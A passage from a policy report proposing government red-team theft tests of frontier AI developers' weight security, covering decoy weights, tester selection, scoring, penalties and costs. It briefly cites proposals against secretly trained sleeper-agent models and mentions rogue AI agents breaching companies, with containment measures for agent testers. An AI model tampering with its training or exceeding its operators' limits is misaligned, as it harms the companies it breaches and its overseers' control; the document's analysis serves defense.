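Other proposals deal mainly with tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry that an attacker could secretly train a model to serve the attacker's interests. They want intelligence agencies to try to break into developers' systems, and private specialists to try to corrupt models. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. The exercise helped bring about what later became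 US Cyber Command. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would test leading developers for similar tampering.

Some papers use nuclear power as a precedent for other kinds of oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, with stricter rules as models become more dangerous. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) classes both civilian nuclear power and advanced AI as "security-critical" and proposes rules for handling incidents.

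The US government's existing tests measure how well AI models can hack, so a model could do very well on them while its owner left the weights poorly guarded. The White House completed a voluntary framework for these tests in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The NSA has a key role, though its deputy director would not name the participating companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the administration has no authority to make model vetting compulsory. A compulsory test of developers' defenses would probably need a new law too.

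None of these proposals is modeled on the force-on-force program, so the design below is inferred from the nuclear and banking records, except where a source is cited.

### Who writes the threat description?

Today, developers mostly write their own descriptions of the attackers they defend against. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied commits the developer to securing the weights of its more dangerous models, but the developer chooses which attackers to plan for. The NRC writes a single description for all plants, while banks use an outside intelligence company that writes a new one for each test.

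A common description of the attacker seems best for AI, because it makes results comparable and prevents the companies that pay for the defenses from choosing the threat they are tested against. An AI regulator should also publish its criteria and record its reasons, which the NRC's commissioners did not do when they removed two weapons from their list in 2003.

It could start with the attackers' resources. Banerjee and Aarne put numbers on the top three of RAND's five security levels:

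| Level the defense should reach | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | About 10 people | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State hacking groups on standard operations | About 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people for several years | Close to $1 billion |

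The regulator could include an ability in the test if attackers with such resources have used it, could buy it, or could recruit someone who has it. The level a developer has to meet would depend on how much harm its model could do if stolen. The regulator would consider cost only at the end, when it stated publicly which attackers a company does not have to stop and which agency is responsible for them. The nuclear rules leave attacks by foreign states to the military. For AI, the NSA is the obvious candidate. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats.

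The regulator must also review the description on a fixed schedule, probably every year. According to Mitch and colleagues, GAO found in 2020 that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade.

### What would the testers try to take?

The testers would try to steal a decoy. Real weights would be a more realistic target, but the testers would have a working copy of the model if they succeeded. The developer would create a file of meaningless numbers with the same size and format as the real weights, then store, move and load it in the same way. The testers would win by getting the decoy, or an agreed share of it, onto a computer that the regulator controls.

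The decoy is a fair substitute only if the developer treats it like the real weights. A developer could put the decoy in its best-protected data center while the real weights moved through weaker ones. An AI regulator should require a list of every place that holds the weights and choose where the decoy goes, as the NRC took over the target sets that plant owners used to draw up. If the testers found a copy that was not on the list, that should count against the developer even if they could not take it.

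Developers rent many of their data centers, so the law would also have to give the testers access to systems that cloud companies own. Otherwise, a developer could avoid much of the test by moving its weights to a rented data center.

### Who attacks, and who pays?

The developer could hire the testers, as banks do. The industry could maintain a shared team, as nuclear plant owners do, or the regulator could employ or assign the testers itself. Having the regulator do it is the most independent option, and there are few enough companies to make it practical. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly suggests that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessors could evaluate AI models before release faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

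The regulator could charge each developer a fee and use it to pay the testers. Developers would then bear the cost, but they would not have the power the nuclear industry had to choose or dismiss the testers.

A small permanent team at the regulator could lead each test and bring in specialists from the NSA, CISA or approved companies. Those specialists should not have worked recently for the developer or its close competitors. The regulator also needs a second source of testers, which the NRC lacked in 2019.

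If the NSA did the testing, developers might suspect it of keeping some of its findings secret, because its spies benefit from unknown flaws in widely used software. The rules should therefore require testers to tell the developer about every weakness they find, including those they did not use.

### Notice, live systems and length

Guards in NRC exercises knew roughly when to expect an attack. The financial model is better here. Developers would know to expect a test each year, but only a few senior people would know when it began. They would need a quick way to ask the regulator whether an intruder was a tester, because staff might otherwise dismiss a real thief as part of the exercise.

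The test should run on live systems, since a copy of the network would lack the forgotten accounts and hurried changes that a thief looks for. Banerjee and Aarne prefer replicas for attempts to corrupt a model, because a mistake could ruin a training run worth millions of dollars, though they are unsure whether replicas are realistic enough. A theft test is safer to run on the live network than a corruption test, because copying a file leaves the original intact. If a step might cause an outage, the testers could show on a replica that it works, then continue on the live network from the next step.

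Twelve weeks, the EU's minimum for bank tests, is a reasonable length for the attack. Real spies can take years, so the testers need head starts to compensate. *AI Security Priorities* suggests giving them an insider's access or detailed knowledge of the systems when they imitate the strongest states. Banerjee and Aarne would give the testers every advantage at first and remove some in each later round, to find out how much defense is enough. British bank tests work the other way, adding help when the testers get stuck. The British order suits a theft test better because if testers with a generous head start were caught, the defenders would be on alert in every later round.

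### How should the regulator score the result?

The NRC's ratings put very different performances in the same category. Suppose testers fail to copy the decoy at two companies. At the first, they make no progress until they receive an employee's access, and the staff then spot them within two days. At the second, they reach the decoy's storage system without help but run out of time. A pass-or-fail score would rate the companies equally, although the second was probably a few days from losing its weights.

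A better record would state how far the testers got in each attempt: into the network, to a system that holds weights, to a copy of the decoy, or out with it. It would also state what help they received and how long the defenders took to notice them and then to respond. The regulator could then define a loss as the decoy getting out before anyone stops it, and still see how close the other attempts came.

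This record should also include the difficulty of each attack to help interpret the result. Difficulty should not limit what attackers may do, although the NRC now plans to use it that way.

### What happens after a failure?

Mitch and colleagues propose deadlines of 30 days for fixing critical weaknesses and 90 days for moderate ones. A company that missed them could face fines, restrictions on training or releasing models, and public disclosure. For the worst violations, fines would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue. *AI Security Priorities* proposes stricter deadlines of two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for serious ones, along with a new test to confirm that the repairs work.

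Nuclear experience supports penalizing developers more for slow repairs than for losing a test. Fear of too many losses kept the OSRE attacks easier than they should have been, and heavy fines for losing would give testers and developers more reason to keep the tests easy. But a loss should have an immediate consequence. The developer should have to close the route the testers used, or move the weights away from it, before the permanent repair is ready. It should also pay for the repeat test. Fines would be appropriate for missing a deadline, leaving weights off the list or warning the defenders.

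If a developer kept failing the tests, the regulator could require it to remove the weights of its most dangerous models from the sites that had failed. This would be costly, but unlike a fine, it would reduce the danger directly.

### What should the public learn?

Once developers had fixed the problems, an AI regulator could publish both the testers' success rate, as the NRC has done for its mock attackers, and the common weaknesses, as the Bank of England does. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing anonymized lessons among the companies. Mitch and colleagues propose publishing yearly totals and naming only companies that broke the rules.

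With only five developers, an anonymous report that one had failed because of a weakness in a new type of data center might identify the company to anyone who follows the industry. The regulator could wait until the company had passed its repeat test and then publish the original result under its name, without describing the attack route. If the company had not finished its repairs within, say, a year, the regulator should disclose that the company had failed to protect its weights, because customers and legislators would have reason to care.

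### How could the program survive a quiet decade?

A security program is easy to cut after a run of good results. NRC managers ended OSRE through the budget, and the 2005 law did not specify who had to organize the exercises. Other programs have lost legal authority or staff. Mitch and colleagues note that Congress let the chemical plant security program's legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the program's rules. The number of staff who investigate health privacy breaches fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose sharply.

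A law for AI developers could prevent the most obvious of these outcomes. It would state that the regulator plans the attack and chooses the attackers, set a minimum frequency for tests, and have no expiration date. It could also require the regulator to score results the same way each time and have an outside auditor check every few years whether the attacks had become easier. Charging the companies fees would partly protect the budget, but it would also give them a reason to lobby for fewer tests.

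The regulator should also count the weaknesses that each test exposed and the developer repaired. A program that reports only losses seems pointless once the losses stop, even if it is still finding problems.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a regulator oversees five developers. Each test involves eight testers and two regulator staff, who spend 4 weeks planning, 12 weeks attacking from three different starting points, and 4 weeks reviewing the results with the defenders. That is 200 person-weeks. A repeat test by the same ten people takes another 3 weeks, bringing the total to 230 person-weeks per developer.

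Testing all five developers annually takes 25 full-time people if each works 46 weeks a year. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, had earlier paired that budget with a staff of 184, or about $460,000 per person. At that rate, the tests would cost roughly $11 million a year, or $2.3 million per developer, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model.

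Each developer would undergo 9,200 hours of testing a year, about 70 times the 131 hours the NRC spent on force-on-force inspections at each plant. The NRC figure apparently leaves out the hours worked by the industry's mock attackers, but most of the difference comes from how long a secret attack on a network takes.

The table shows what different testing schedules would achieve. This assumes that testers succeed in 30 percent of their attempts against a weak developer, that attempts are independent, and that the developer stays weak until a test exposes it.

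| | Every three years | Every year | Twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| Yearly cost | $4 million | $11 million | $23 million |
| Chance the weak developer loses nothing in three years | 34% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Average time until a test exposes it | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months |

Annual testing looks like a reasonable compromise, but a single round would often miss weak developers. If two of the five developers were weak, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one got through its first test without a loss. The figures also depend on how weak the developer is. A company that would lose one attempt in ten would have a 39 percent chance of getting through three annual tests without a loss. If all three attempts at a company depended on the same weakness, they would reveal little more than one attempt would.

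Developers with strong security would also lose sometimes. If testers made three independent attempts a year against each of four such developers, and each attempt had a 3 percent chance of success, there would be a 31 percent chance that at least one developer lost in a given year. This is another reason not to fine developers automatically for losing.

The three-year schedule would also leave even one ten-person team without enough work. The regulator would have to share its testers with other agencies or hire them again for each test, and it could easily lose the skills it needed.

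### Would the testers create a new danger?

After a few tests, the regulator would know how to get into the networks of several leading AI companies, and any foreign intelligence service would want that knowledge. The NRC schedule left behind in a file cabinet and the leaks at Y-12 are reasons to worry that the regulator would not keep such information secret.

The developers' own security teams and hired testers already have much of this information, so the added danger is mainly that one office would hold all of it. The regulator could reduce that danger by leaving detailed findings on the developer's premises, keeping only summaries, and assigning separate teams to competing companies. It could also destroy the testers' notes once a repeat test confirmed the repairs. *AI Security Priorities* recommends assessors with security clearances and strict rules for handling data, but warns against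 letting companies cite trade secrets to block the most important tests.

These precautions would make it harder for auditors to check the testers' work later. A sealed copy of the record at another agency would be a sensible compromise.

### Would a pass give false comfort?

Eight people attacking for 12 weeks put in 96 person-weeks. An SL4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, would put in about 4,600, almost 50 times as many. The head starts make up for some of this gap, but nobody knows how much. Passing would show that a developer's defenses could stop a skilled team of roughly SL3 size with some inside help. The regulator should describe the result in those words, because calling the developer "secure against state attackers" would be misleading.

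False comfort is already a problem without tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed public cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. A test of known difficulty would be a better basis for confidence than the absence of confirmed cases, as long as developers did not overstate what a pass showed.

### Are there enough good testers?

According to *AI Security Priorities*, no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. Most people with that skill work for intelligence agencies, which need them for other jobs, and private companies can usually pay more. The NRC had a milder version of this problem in 2009, when most of its headquarters force-on-force inspectors were new to the role.

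The illustrative program needs 20 testers, which seems feasible if the NSA lends some of them. Finding enough for 50 developers would be much harder. Head starts also help here by reducing the need for the rare experts who can find unknown software flaws. The regulator could assume that a state would find such a flaw and let ordinary testers continue from there. This would show whether the remaining defenses worked, but not how likely a state was to get past the first one.

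The regulator could also pay testers well and let them move between government and industry, but those who moved would take knowledge of developers' defenses with them. The regulator could reasonably require testers to wait before joining a competitor of any company they had tested.

### Is any fixed schedule too slow?

Annual tests would be too infrequent for companies that can rebuild their defenses in a few months. The regulator would also have to run smaller tests after specific changes, such as when a developer opens a new data center, moves weights to a new provider, or trains a model that would be more dangerous if stolen. A smaller test by a four-person team over three weeks would take 12 person-weeks, about 6 percent of the labor for a full test, not counting the repeat test. Two smaller tests per developer each year would add fewer than three people to the staff.

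The regulator needs to learn about the changes, and resident inspectors could report them. Placing two at each of the five developers would take ten people. Fist and colleagues also want the government to station staff inside AI companies, mainly to keep it informed about research and risks. Residents would not replace attackers, since they might become friendly with the staff they watch and would probably lack the skills to find a hidden route. They also should not know when the secret test begins.

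### AI agents as testers

AI agents could make frequent tests much cheaper. Rosen and Covino propose that CISA and the NSA use AI systems to run more penetration tests on federal networks. Those networks would be a sensible place to learn how well agents work before anyone uses them on a developer's network. Real attackers use AI too, so a test by people alone would increasingly understate what a small group can do. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months. At that rate, agents would become about five times as capable between annual tests.

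But agents can go beyond what their operators intended. Stanciuc reported that rogue agents had breached companies only weeks before the White House completed its testing framework.

A theft test has to find out whether the file can leave the network, so the regulator could not simply cut its agents off from the internet. It could instead divide the work between agents and human testers. Agents would look for weaknesses on a fixed list of systems, behind network limits they could not change, and a person would approve each move to a new system. Human testers would then send the decoy out, and only to the regulator's computer. The agents' operators would also need to watch them in real time, since an agent that entered a supplier's network could do damage before anyone read its logs.

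Choosing an AI model to carry out the attack creates a conflict of interest that the nuclear program never faced, because some of the strongest models come from the companies that the regulator would test. If the regulator attacked one developer with a competitor's model, running on the competitor's servers, the competitor could receive a detailed account of the developer's weaknesses. If it used the developer's own model, the developer's logs could reveal the secret test. The regulator could run a leading commercial model on government computers, but the government would then have another set of valuable weights to protect. An openly available model would avoid these problems, though it might be a weaker attacker.

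Agents would be most useful between the annual tests, checking every week whether old repairs still work. They would need access only to the repaired systems, so they would have less opportunity to cause trouble elsewhere.
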